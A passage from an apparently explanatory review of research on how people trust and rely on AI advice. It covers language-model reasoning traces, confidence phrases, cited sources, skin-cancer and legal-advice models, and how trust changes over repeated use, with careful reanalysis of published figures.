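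It is also unclear whether people needed practice at reading the chart or at the task itself. Those who had high transparency in the last block had already completed 100 missions, 50 at low transparency and 50 in which they could choose the detailed display, so they may have improved at either. The researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group 100 missions with the high-transparency display and another group 100 without it, then testing both with the display.

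Practice did not noticeably help people catch errors. Correct rejection rates did not differ significantly between high and low transparency in either experiment, and neither experiment showed a significant interaction with block order. Each block of 50 missions contained about ten wrong recommendations, and participants found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. That may be too few mistakes to learn from, but people in most workplaces would see even fewer, often without feedback.

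### Trained operators

Participants in the Western Australian experiments were novices who learned the task in a single session and were still improving when it ended. Real operators know their work far better, so they might need less explanation or make better use of it. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency with licensed operating crews in three experiments on a full nuclear power plant simulator.

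In the first two experiments, the displays showed what automation was doing to individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protection systems and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The crews performed better with this information. In the third experiment, the automation took over the steps of operating procedures and its own displays showed its activity, but the researchers did not find the same benefits.

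The first two results are evidence against the idea that only novices benefit from transparency. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies of ship navigation and automated driving in which transparency generally improved the performance of experienced people. But the automation in the third nuclear experiment was more like the vehicle adviser, because it decided on a course of action instead of controlling one component. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to such systems.

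The tasks also differed. The nuclear crews supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, while the students in the vehicle experiments accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time. The simulator experiments therefore cannot show whether experts who see an adviser's reasoning would catch more of its mistakes than novices who see it.

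## Answers from language models with and without their reasoning

The bar chart in the vehicle experiments showed the adviser's calculations. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no comparable calculations to show, because it computes its answers through a vast number of small operations that mean nothing to a reader. Any explanation the user gets is therefore more text from a model. In experiments, such text has usually made people more willing to accept an answer, but has less reliably helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

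### What a provider can show

Many current models are reasoning models, which developers train to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before answering. A provider can show users the answer alone, the full trace, a summary of the trace, or a post-hoc explanation.

None of these is guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to reflect how the model arrived at its answer. The trace comes closest, because the model computes its answer from both the question and the trace. But the answer can also depend on things the trace never mentions, and some of the written steps may have no effect on it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several experiments on this. Some found that models do not always follow their own traces. Others found that the correctness of a trace is only loosely connected to the correctness of the answer,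 and that a model can answer correctly even when its trace makes no sense.

A summary omits whatever the reasoning trace omits, and the model that writes it may leave out more. A post-hoc explanation is the least closely tied to the process that produced the answer, because it is written afterward to justify that answer, possibly by a different model.

According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide their models' reasoning traces and show users what seems to be a summary. DeepSeek gives access to the full trace of its R1 model.

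Full traces can be very long. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens for a small version of R1 on mathematics questions. They built a tool that divides a trace into labelled phases, which readers can open to see the original text. In a study, 18 people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort with the tool than when they read the raw text. Palod and colleagues tested a different skill, noticing that the answer is wrong.

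### Five ways to present the answer to a hard problem

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem themselves, because people who can solve it don't need the explanation.

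Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the questions, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, were the same for everyone. The other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the question and the answer. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, written by another model in fewer than 250 words. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation, which a different DeepSeek model wrote when asked to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect.

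| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Full trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

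Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is another name for the hit rate. The last three columns follow from the published figures. Since half of the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, and therefore

wrong answers accepted = recall + 100% − 2 × accuracy

For the full trace, this gives 76.0 + 100 − 120.8, or about 55 per cent. Palod and colleagues also report this rate directly, and their figures differ from the derived ones by less than 1.5 percentage points.

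### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The figures for the trace don't fit this description. Compared with the answer alone, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and sensitivity was three times as high.

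The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by five. That five-point rise was the largest increase in over-reliance in the experiment.

People who saw the full trace were exactly as accurate as those who read the two-sided explanation and marginally better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that improved this ability. The two groups differed mainly in how readily they accepted answers. People who read arguments on both sides accepted 57 per cent of all answers, while those who read the trace accepted about 65 per cent. A two-sided explanation would therefore suit tasks in which accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

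Palod and colleagues also write that traces and post-hoc explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for those who saw the trace. They suggest that people with no explanation had too little knowledge to judge. If so, the explanations gave the other groups something useful.

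All of these comparisons are uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgements on right answers and 100 on wrong ones, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points even if every judgement is independent. The trace's 15-point effect on right answers would be just significant (p of about 0.02) if it were the only planned comparison. None of the differences in the acceptance of wrong answers would be significant, including the 11 points between the one-sided and two-sided explanations. Half of the judgements on wrong answers concerned the same two questions, so a single convincing mistake could have shifted the results. The experiment is too small to show that traces are informative, but it gives no good reason to believe that they aren't.

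The paper's later analyses suggest where the trace's benefit came from. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published figures allow separate acceptance rates for the two kinds of response:

| Full trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Participant found it helpful (56.5% of responses) | 89% | 84% |
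| Participant found it unhelpful (43.5% of responses) | 53% | 22% |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, as Palod and colleagues say. When they found it unhelpful, they could tell them apart well. A confused or unconvincing trace may therefore have worked as a warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may also have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided to reject the answer.

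If bad traces do serve as warnings, a summary could remove the warning. R1's traces include doubts and second checks, while the researchers told the summarising model to be concise and to highlight key events and outcomes. Sensitivity was lower with the summary than with the trace, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect is worth testing in a larger experiment because most users see summaries.

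Participants also said in advance whether they could solve each problem. The researchers designed the experiment around problems people could not solve, and on those the trace did best, with 58.9 per cent of judgements correct. The summary and the two-sided explanation followed at about 57 per cent, and the answer alone came last at 46.7 per cent. The two-sided explanation did best only on problems that people thought they might solve with more time (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.7 for the trace). These gaps are much too small to rank the formats.

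The helpfulness ratings show that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation. In 83 per cent of cases, they rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written that explanation afterwards. They gave the actual reasoning trace the lowest rating.

The two-sided format has its own limitation, because a model can argue against any answer, even a correct one, by describing hypothetical mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer consisted of mistakes that someone *might* have made, such as getting −1 for a step where the correct value is 1. Such arguments help only if the reader can tell a hypothetical mistake from a real one, or if the arguments against wrong answers happen to be better.

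### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

Instead of arguments for both sides, a model's answer could include a confidence level. For a multiple-choice question, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer tends to be higher when the answer is right. Researchers can read this probability, but users normally see only the text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. Their 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Some were multiple-choice questions from a standard set of exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The others were trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence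 varied widely, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. If the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and about 0.3 for people. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

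In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The researchers varied the certainty of this phrase (low, medium or high) independently of the explanation's length.

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. The evidence was strong both for long explanations over short ones and for short ones over none. But the extra text did not help them discriminate: the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. The data fit "no difference" about four times as well as they fit a difference. This is a clearer demonstration of persuasion without information than anything in Palod and colleagues' results, and it comes from varying length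 while the answer stays the same. (Both scores are below those for ordinary explanations, probably because the phrases of certainty in this experiment had nothing to do with how sure the model was.)

People were much less confident after reading "I am not sure" than after reading "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. With these responses, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than people who had read the ordinary explanations.

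According to UC Irvine's news release (2025), models can "be trained to provide explanations that enable users to gauge uncertainty". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the researchers did not train a model to do this or show anyone a full set of matched explanations. They selected the matching cases afterwards, and participants had seen just as many misleading phrases. People who learned that the phrases were reliable might have used them even more.

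Better discrimination did not lead to better answers. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose one themselves, and in 82 per cent of cases they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Selecting the responses with matching phrases did not improve their choices either. A warning that an answer is doubtful has limited use for someone who can't find a better one, although outside the study they could look it up or ask an expert.

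The confidence scores in Rai and colleagues' database experiment were all above 95 per cent, and Tatasciore and colleagues' accurate confidence labels brought no overall gain. Steyvers and colleagues' result is more encouraging, perhaps because their participants had very little other information to judge the answers by. The models in their study are old, and a current one would get far more of these questions right. People's high confidence would then be more accurate, but they would be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

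### Sources and contradictions

Participants in both studies had only the model's text to judge by. Links to outside sources let people check that text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied links and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. The questions had definite answers, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources to verify what ChatGPT told them and became suspicious when it contradicted itself.

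The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Theta's responses were edited output from ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Its answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources, and each participant saw all eight combinations.

| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
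|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Adding sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their final answer and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Only sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Explanations increased over-reliance, as the one-sided explanation seemed to do in Palod and colleagues' experiment, and Kim and colleagues' study is considerably larger. Its explanations were supporting details for an answer, not reasoning traces, so the result is weak evidence about whether a raw trace would have the same effect.

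Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. The contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have been less convincing for other reasons too. Still, the finding fits the idea that a good explanation of a wrong answer misleads users and a visibly bad one protects them.

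Sources help only if they are relevant and people use them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. In an experiment in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people chose which of two responses they trusted more. Sources had the strongest positive effect of the features tested, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored them.

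### Finding a flaw in the reasoning

Two more studies planted errors in step-by-step reasoning and asked people to find them. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a picture and a short text. A model gave a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning was either sound or had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail.

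Each of the 800 participants saw one case. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| | Sound reasoning | Missing step | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Agreement (1 to 7) | 4.21 | 4.00 | 3.52 | 3.38 |
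| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.33 | 2.22 |

People found most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60 per cent of the omissions. After adjusting for the errors they reported in sound reasoning, their sensitivity was about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions because the reader has to know what the text should contain. Some participants may also have reasonably regarded the missing step as too obvious to state.

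Omissions are the most common flaw in practice. Park and colleagues examined the unedited reasoning of six models that work with images and text, and found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of it. The same models detected only 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions in the experiment's material. Asking them specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90 per cent, but they then also flagged half of the sound explanations.

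Participants who missed an error gave ratings close to those for sound reasoning, with an average trust of 3.12. Those who reported the error gave an average of 1.99. People do seem to adjust their trust when they notice a flaw, so the difficulty is noticing it. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error. They point out that this does not show that agreement made people less attentive, because finding an error could equally have lowered their agreement.

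The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning. Some versions used cautious words such as "might" and "perhaps", others used "definitely" or "without doubt", and the rest were neutral. People reported an error in 50.4 per cent of the cautious versions, 47.0 per cent of the neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of the confident ones. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the reported percentages appear to include the sound reasoning, because the average for the flawed reasoning alone would be about 58 per cent. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. A confident tone could make people less willing to report errors without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. Park and colleagues also note that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people's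 ability to detect flaws did decline somewhat.

Tone left trust unchanged here, while phrases of certainty had a large effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "I am not sure that the answer is A" is a direct statement about the answer, while a "perhaps" in the middle of an argument is easy to overlook. The subject may also matter, since people have their own opinions on moral questions but few have any on an exam question outside their field.

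Every participant in Park and colleagues' study saw some reasoning, so the results cannot show whether people would have judged the verdicts better or worse without it. The detection rates are probably also higher than in ordinary use, because asking people explicitly about errors encourages them to look for some.

The layout of the reasoning may matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors planted in GPT-5's reasoning, which averaged fewer than four steps. They identified the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but 57.1 per cent of the time when the reasoning began with a plan and then carried it out.

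Lim and colleagues emphasise that people still liked the version with a plan best, and that it caused more false alarms. Both differences are tiny. The preference was 13 votes to 11, and the false alarm rates of 19.2 and 7.7 per cent match five and two mistakes in 26 judgements. The gap in finding the faulty step is much larger and less likely to be chance, although it rests on only about 20 judgements per format. Participants also saw the same problem in six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare a faulty version with a sound one. Finding an error is much harder for a user who has only a single 15,000-token trace.

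### Detailed evidence for researchers

An interface can also point out what an answer omits. PaperTrail, a tool for asking questions about scientific papers, breaks both a language model's answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that no paper supports and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface of the same name with 26 researchers. Each researcher completed two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that showed ordinary source citations. In each task, they questioned a model about some papers and then edited text the model had written.

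The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail. Longer explanations had the opposite effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that a longer explanation adds arguments for the answer, while PaperTrail adds information about the answer's weaknesses.

The lower trust made no detectable difference to reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's text into the participant's final version. Participants changed about as much of the text with PaperTrail as without it, and were about as confident in the result. Lee and See's account allows for this, because workload and time pressure can keep trust from affecting reliance. Participants appreciated the breakdown into claims but found the interface cluttered. Martin-Boyle and colleagues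 believe participants kept the model's text to avoid a demanding task.

With 26 people, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance. Edit distance is also a crude measure, because it does not distinguish correcting an error from rephrasing a sentence. A participant who deleted one false claim would have changed only a few words, and one who checked every claim and found no errors would have changed nothing. The researchers would have had to count the model's errors that remained in the edited text to find out whether PaperTrail improved reliance.

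## How trust changes over repeated use: skin checks, legal estimates and drivers' schedules

The researchers who tried PaperTrail trusted the language model less afterwards. That may have been a sensible correction or an overreaction, and one rating after one task isn't enough to tell which. Experimenters have to measure trust over repeated use and compare it with the system's record to find out whether trust comes to match performance.

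### Five introductions to a skin-cancer model

Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK assess an AI model that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs. Each person saw 15 predictions, each made up of a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, a second score for how familiar this kind of picture was to the model, and a map of the areas that most affected the result. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. They had a reason to be realistic, because the tenth of participants who estimated the model's accuracy best earned a bonus.

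The five groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also read a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

The researchers computed calibration as the distance between a person's average rating and a benchmark of the model's performance. If someone's average rating was 70 and the model got 60 per cent of that person's cases right, the distance was 10 points. They repeated the calculation with six benchmarks, including the model's general accuracy, its accuracy on the cases the person saw, and its recall (the share of real melanomas it caught).

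Only the warning had a reliable effect, and only on the case-by-case ratings. The averages below follow from the paper's statistical models.

| Information before use | Trust (0 to 100) | Estimated accuracy (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the warning | 73 | 75 |

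People who read that the model was fragile trusted it about six points more than people who saw no examples. It's hard to attribute this to the warning, because the first group also saw two examples. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one example of each kind but no warning. That difference was only two or three points and not significant (p = 0.42 for trust and 0.19 for estimated accuracy). Ratings tended to rise with the amount of information, so people may have taken a fuller introduction as a sign of a more serious product.

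Whether six extra points are an improvement depends on the benchmark, because raising a rating moves it closer to a higher measure of performance but further from a lower one. The two groups' calibration differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. Participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole, but the difference between the groups on that measure disappeared once the researchers allowed for background factors such as a general tendency to trust AI.

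### The cases people happened to see

The researchers showed each participant one of five sets of 15 predictions. The set explained about 31 per cent of the variance in the calibration of case-by-case trust, while the introduction added only about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with a system matters more than what people learn about it in advance, and that participants seem to have picked up on differences in quality between the sets.

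The 31 per cent is poor evidence for that, because a figure like this can come from the way they calculated calibration. Suppose every participant rated every prediction 70 without looking at it. People whose set was 65 per cent correct would be five points off, and people whose set was 50 per cent correct would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all of the variance in calibration, although nobody had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The trust ratings are better evidence. The set explained 6.4 per cent of their variance, about as much as the introduction did (5.4 per cent), and some of the set's effect may reflect how confident the scores looked.

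The average trust rating, 70, was close to the model's accuracy on the cases people saw. Ventura's team suspects this was a coincidence. Many people asked for a number out of 100 may settle around 70, and that rating would have been 13 points too high for Rai and colleagues' database model.

Calibration did not visibly improve over the 15 cases, though the researchers could not reliably estimate how it changed. Trust fell slightly, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introduction. The average questionnaire score barely changed, from 3.93 to 3.89 out of 5.

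I would be wrong to read this as a failure to learn, though, because participants had almost nothing to learn from.

Participants had a checklist for recognising melanoma and the scores on the screen, but the researchers didn't tell them which lesions were cancer. Someone who checks a mole with an app at home is in much the same position, so the result may be realistic for that use. It provides little evidence about people who do find out whether the advice was right.

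Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were nearly interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. In later experiments, researchers may therefore lose little by asking for an accuracy estimate, which they can check, instead of a trust rating.

### Advice on jail terms

Patricia Kahr and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology have studied how trust and reliance change from one case to the next. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail term in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model. The model was either accurate or inaccurate, and its explanations were either human-like or abstract. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis of this design and added a replication, which gave similar results. Participants gave estimates before and after seeing the advice,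 so the revisions showed how much they relied on it.

People trusted the accurate model more and relied on it more. Their trust in it grew over the 20 cases, while their reliance held steady. Steady reliance is fine if the model is good, but reliance on a poor model should fall as its bad estimates accumulate, and the experiments found no such decline.

Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. If they had worked purely by persuasion, they should have increased reliance on the inaccurate model too. People may have discounted sensible-sounding reasons that came with poor estimates. This is more encouraging than most results on language models, but it concerns the model's overall accuracy and doesn't show that people could tell the same model's good estimates from its bad ones.

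Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in earlier rounds predicted reliance in later ones, and vice versa. This could be partly because some people are more trusting than others in every round. The link still matters in practice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made 30 diagnoses with a simulated assistant. After each one, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. The rates below cover cases in which the doctor initially disagreed with the assistant.

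| | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis, trust high | 26% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis, trust lower | 8% |
| Rejected a right diagnosis, trust low | 68% |
| Rejected a right diagnosis, trust higher | 40% |

The researchers generated the assistant's answers without regard to how much the doctor trusted it. A lucky or unlucky run could therefore change what a doctor did with the next diagnosis, although the assistant was no better or worse than before. (The high-trust and low-trust moments may also have come partly from different doctors.)

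### Early and late errors

Even a system that is usually right makes mistakes, and their timing is largely luck. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) tested whether that timing matters. Their 208 participants judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from a model that performed well overall but made errors either early or late.

| | Trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
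| Early errors | Fell, then recovered quickly | Fell, then recovered |
| Late errors | Fell, then recovered quickly | No significant fall |

Kahr and colleagues interpret this as tolerance, with people forgiving an occasional mistake by a system they have seen do well. Someone who only tracked how often the system was right would behave in much the same way. An adviser's accuracy is 50 per cent after one right answer and one wrong one, but 92 per cent after 12 right answers and one wrong one, so it can be reasonable to react more strongly to an early error. After 14 cases, the record is the same whichever case went wrong, and it would be a mistake to still hold the early error against the adviser. The recovery suggests that most participants did not.

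Other studies give more reason for concern about bad starts. Kahr's five-study dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), reports that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and lead to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* reports that people underused an algorithm's advice after early errors, and that rejecting advice once made them more likely to reject it again. Outside an experiment, a person who rejects advice may never find out that it was right, so the effects of a bad start could last much longer than they did in the legal cases.

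Trust can also rise when the system hasn't improved. The paper *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study in which people's trust in a small humanoid robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed constant. This was a correction if they had been too wary at first; otherwise they had just got used to the errors. Kahr's dissertation likewise found that familiarity made people more tolerant of errors, and adds that this tolerance may not always be appropriate.

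### From half an hour to several years

Most of this evidence comes from brief use. Ventura's participants spent about 34 minutes on the whole study, including questionnaires, and the legal experiments had 14 or 20 cases. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session and measure their results immediately, so they cannot show whether an effect lasts. In the vehicle experiments, a clear benefit of high transparency appeared only after 100 missions, which is one reason to doubt that half an hour is enough.

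In one experiment in Kahr's dissertation, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks, and the AI's performance changed during that time. People did not always adapt well to such changes. Two weeks is long for a study in this field, but short compared with how long a planning system stays in use.

For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics staff who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The staff had come to trust the system even though they could list its flaws. Inconsistency, including frequent attempts to improve the system, disturbed their trust. An update may make a system more accurate, but it also outdates some of what users have learned about its mistakes. Single-session experiments would miss this effect because the system usually stays the same throughout.

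To protect their colleagues' well-being, the staff also overrode decisions they knew were correct. A planner might refuse to give a tired driver the most efficient route. Under the usual measures, this would count as under-reliance, even though the planner has judged the advice accurately and is considering something the system leaves out. An explanation of the route would not change the planner's decision, and the planner would probably be right to stick to it.

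Interviews like these are limited because they rely on people's memories of their earlier trust and exclude staff who disliked the system enough to leave.

### A week of drivers' schedules

A field trial can follow trust as it develops, with real money at stake. In *Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024), 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash, spent seven days using a tool that recommended when to work.

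The tool first estimates what a driver would earn in each hour of the week. It then chooses the hours that

maximise Σ eᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where eᵢⱼ is the estimated earnings for hour j on day i, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the tool recommends working then and 0 if it doesn't. It may choose only hours when the driver is free, up to a daily or weekly limit. With a weekly limit alone, the answer is simply the best-paid free hours. Drivers could instead set an earnings target, and the tool would look for the fewest hours that reached it. Either way, the schedule can be only as good as the estimates, and earnings vary with demand that neither the driver nor the tool can see.

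The researchers compared four ways of showing the estimates:

| Display | What the driver saw |
|---|---|
| Reference | Average earnings for the week and for each hour |
| Daily | Average earnings for each day and for each hour |
| Range | An average, a pessimistic and an optimistic figure for the week and for each hour |
| Hedged range | The same figures, described as what "a driver following this schedule" earns on average |

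The pessimistic figure was based on the 10th percentile of past earnings (the level below which a tenth of results fall), and the optimistic figure on the 90th.

Drivers' trust depended on how accurate they thought the estimates had been. Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. Daily figures and hedged wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low.

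Showing drivers a range instead of only an average changes which results look like mistakes. Suppose the tool estimates $600 for the week and the driver earns $520. The estimate looks $80 too high if the driver saw only the average, but correct if the driver saw a range of $450 to $750. If the ranges are accurate, showing them is a good way to gain trust, because drivers also learn how much earnings vary. But a tool could gain trust just as easily with ranges that are far too wide or estimates that are deliberately low. Drivers also never saw what a different schedule would have earned, so an accurate estimate gave them little evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

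The 51 drivers were split across four displays, with only about 13 people per display, so the differences between displays are tentative. In interviews, the drivers also described very different experiences with the tool, so the average for a display may describe few of its drivers well.

### Learning or disappointment

The driver who falls $80 short may trust the tool less for a good reason or a bad one, and we can't tell which from the size of the drop in trust. For example, two users of a hypothetical model that is right 60 per cent of the time could each become 20 points less confident in it, one for a good reason and the other for a bad one.

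| | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy before use | 85% | 60% |
| Expected accuracy after use | 65% | 40% |
| Distance from the truth before use | 25 points | 0 points |
| Distance from the truth after use | 5 points | 20 points |

C has learned something about the model. D was right at first but has overreacted, perhaps to a few striking errors. The falls in trust that Rai and colleagues recorded could be of either kind.

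Learning how far to trust an AI system often starts with disappointment, because people who expect too much of it have to be disappointed before they can correct themselves. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a deepfake-detection experiment, takes its title from the idea that people adjust their trust according to what they had expected. When people are learning, their trust stops falling once it matches the system's actual record, and recovers if it has fallen too far, whereas trust that reflects only disappointment may stop falling at any level. Researchers therefore need several measurements to distinguish learning from disappointment.

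### Users who do not revise their beliefs

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, with ten problems of each kind. The AI's accuracy differed across the three kinds of task. On every problem, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

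The researchers compared these statements with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the person's belief at the start, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and S is how firmly the person holds the starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Suppose p is 70 per cent and S is 10. One wrong answer should lower the belief to 7/11, or about 64 per cent, and one right answer should instead raise it to 8/11, or about 73 per cent. To estimate S, the researchers asked people in advance what they would believe after a single right or wrong answer. When the replies made no sense, the researchers usually set S to 10.

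On average, people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the rule prescribes. They also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief three or four points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to start afresh, but some carry-over seems reasonable, since skill at one task is at least weak evidence of skill at another.

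*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), by the same researchers, reanalysed the data and found that the average combined two very different kinds of response. After 67.3 per cent of problems, people did not change their stated belief. When they did change it, they moved about as far as the rule prescribes. The slope, which would be 1 for someone who followed the rule exactly, was 0.494 over the classified data and 0.949 among the changes. Leaving out the problems with no change was likely to raise the slope whatever people were thinking, so the second figure does not show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they pay attention.

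The comparison between people is more telling. Some participants never changed their stated belief within a task, on any of the 30 problems.

| Average distance from the AI's actual accuracy | Start of task | End of task |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed their stated belief | 29.5 points | 29.5 points |
| Changed it at least once | 30.5 points | 21.1 points |

The people who never changed their beliefs had as much reason to change them as everyone else, because they started about as far from the truth and the feedback contradicted their beliefs by about as much. Those who did change their beliefs reduced their error by about a third over ten problems. The rule with an S of 10 would have reduced it by half.

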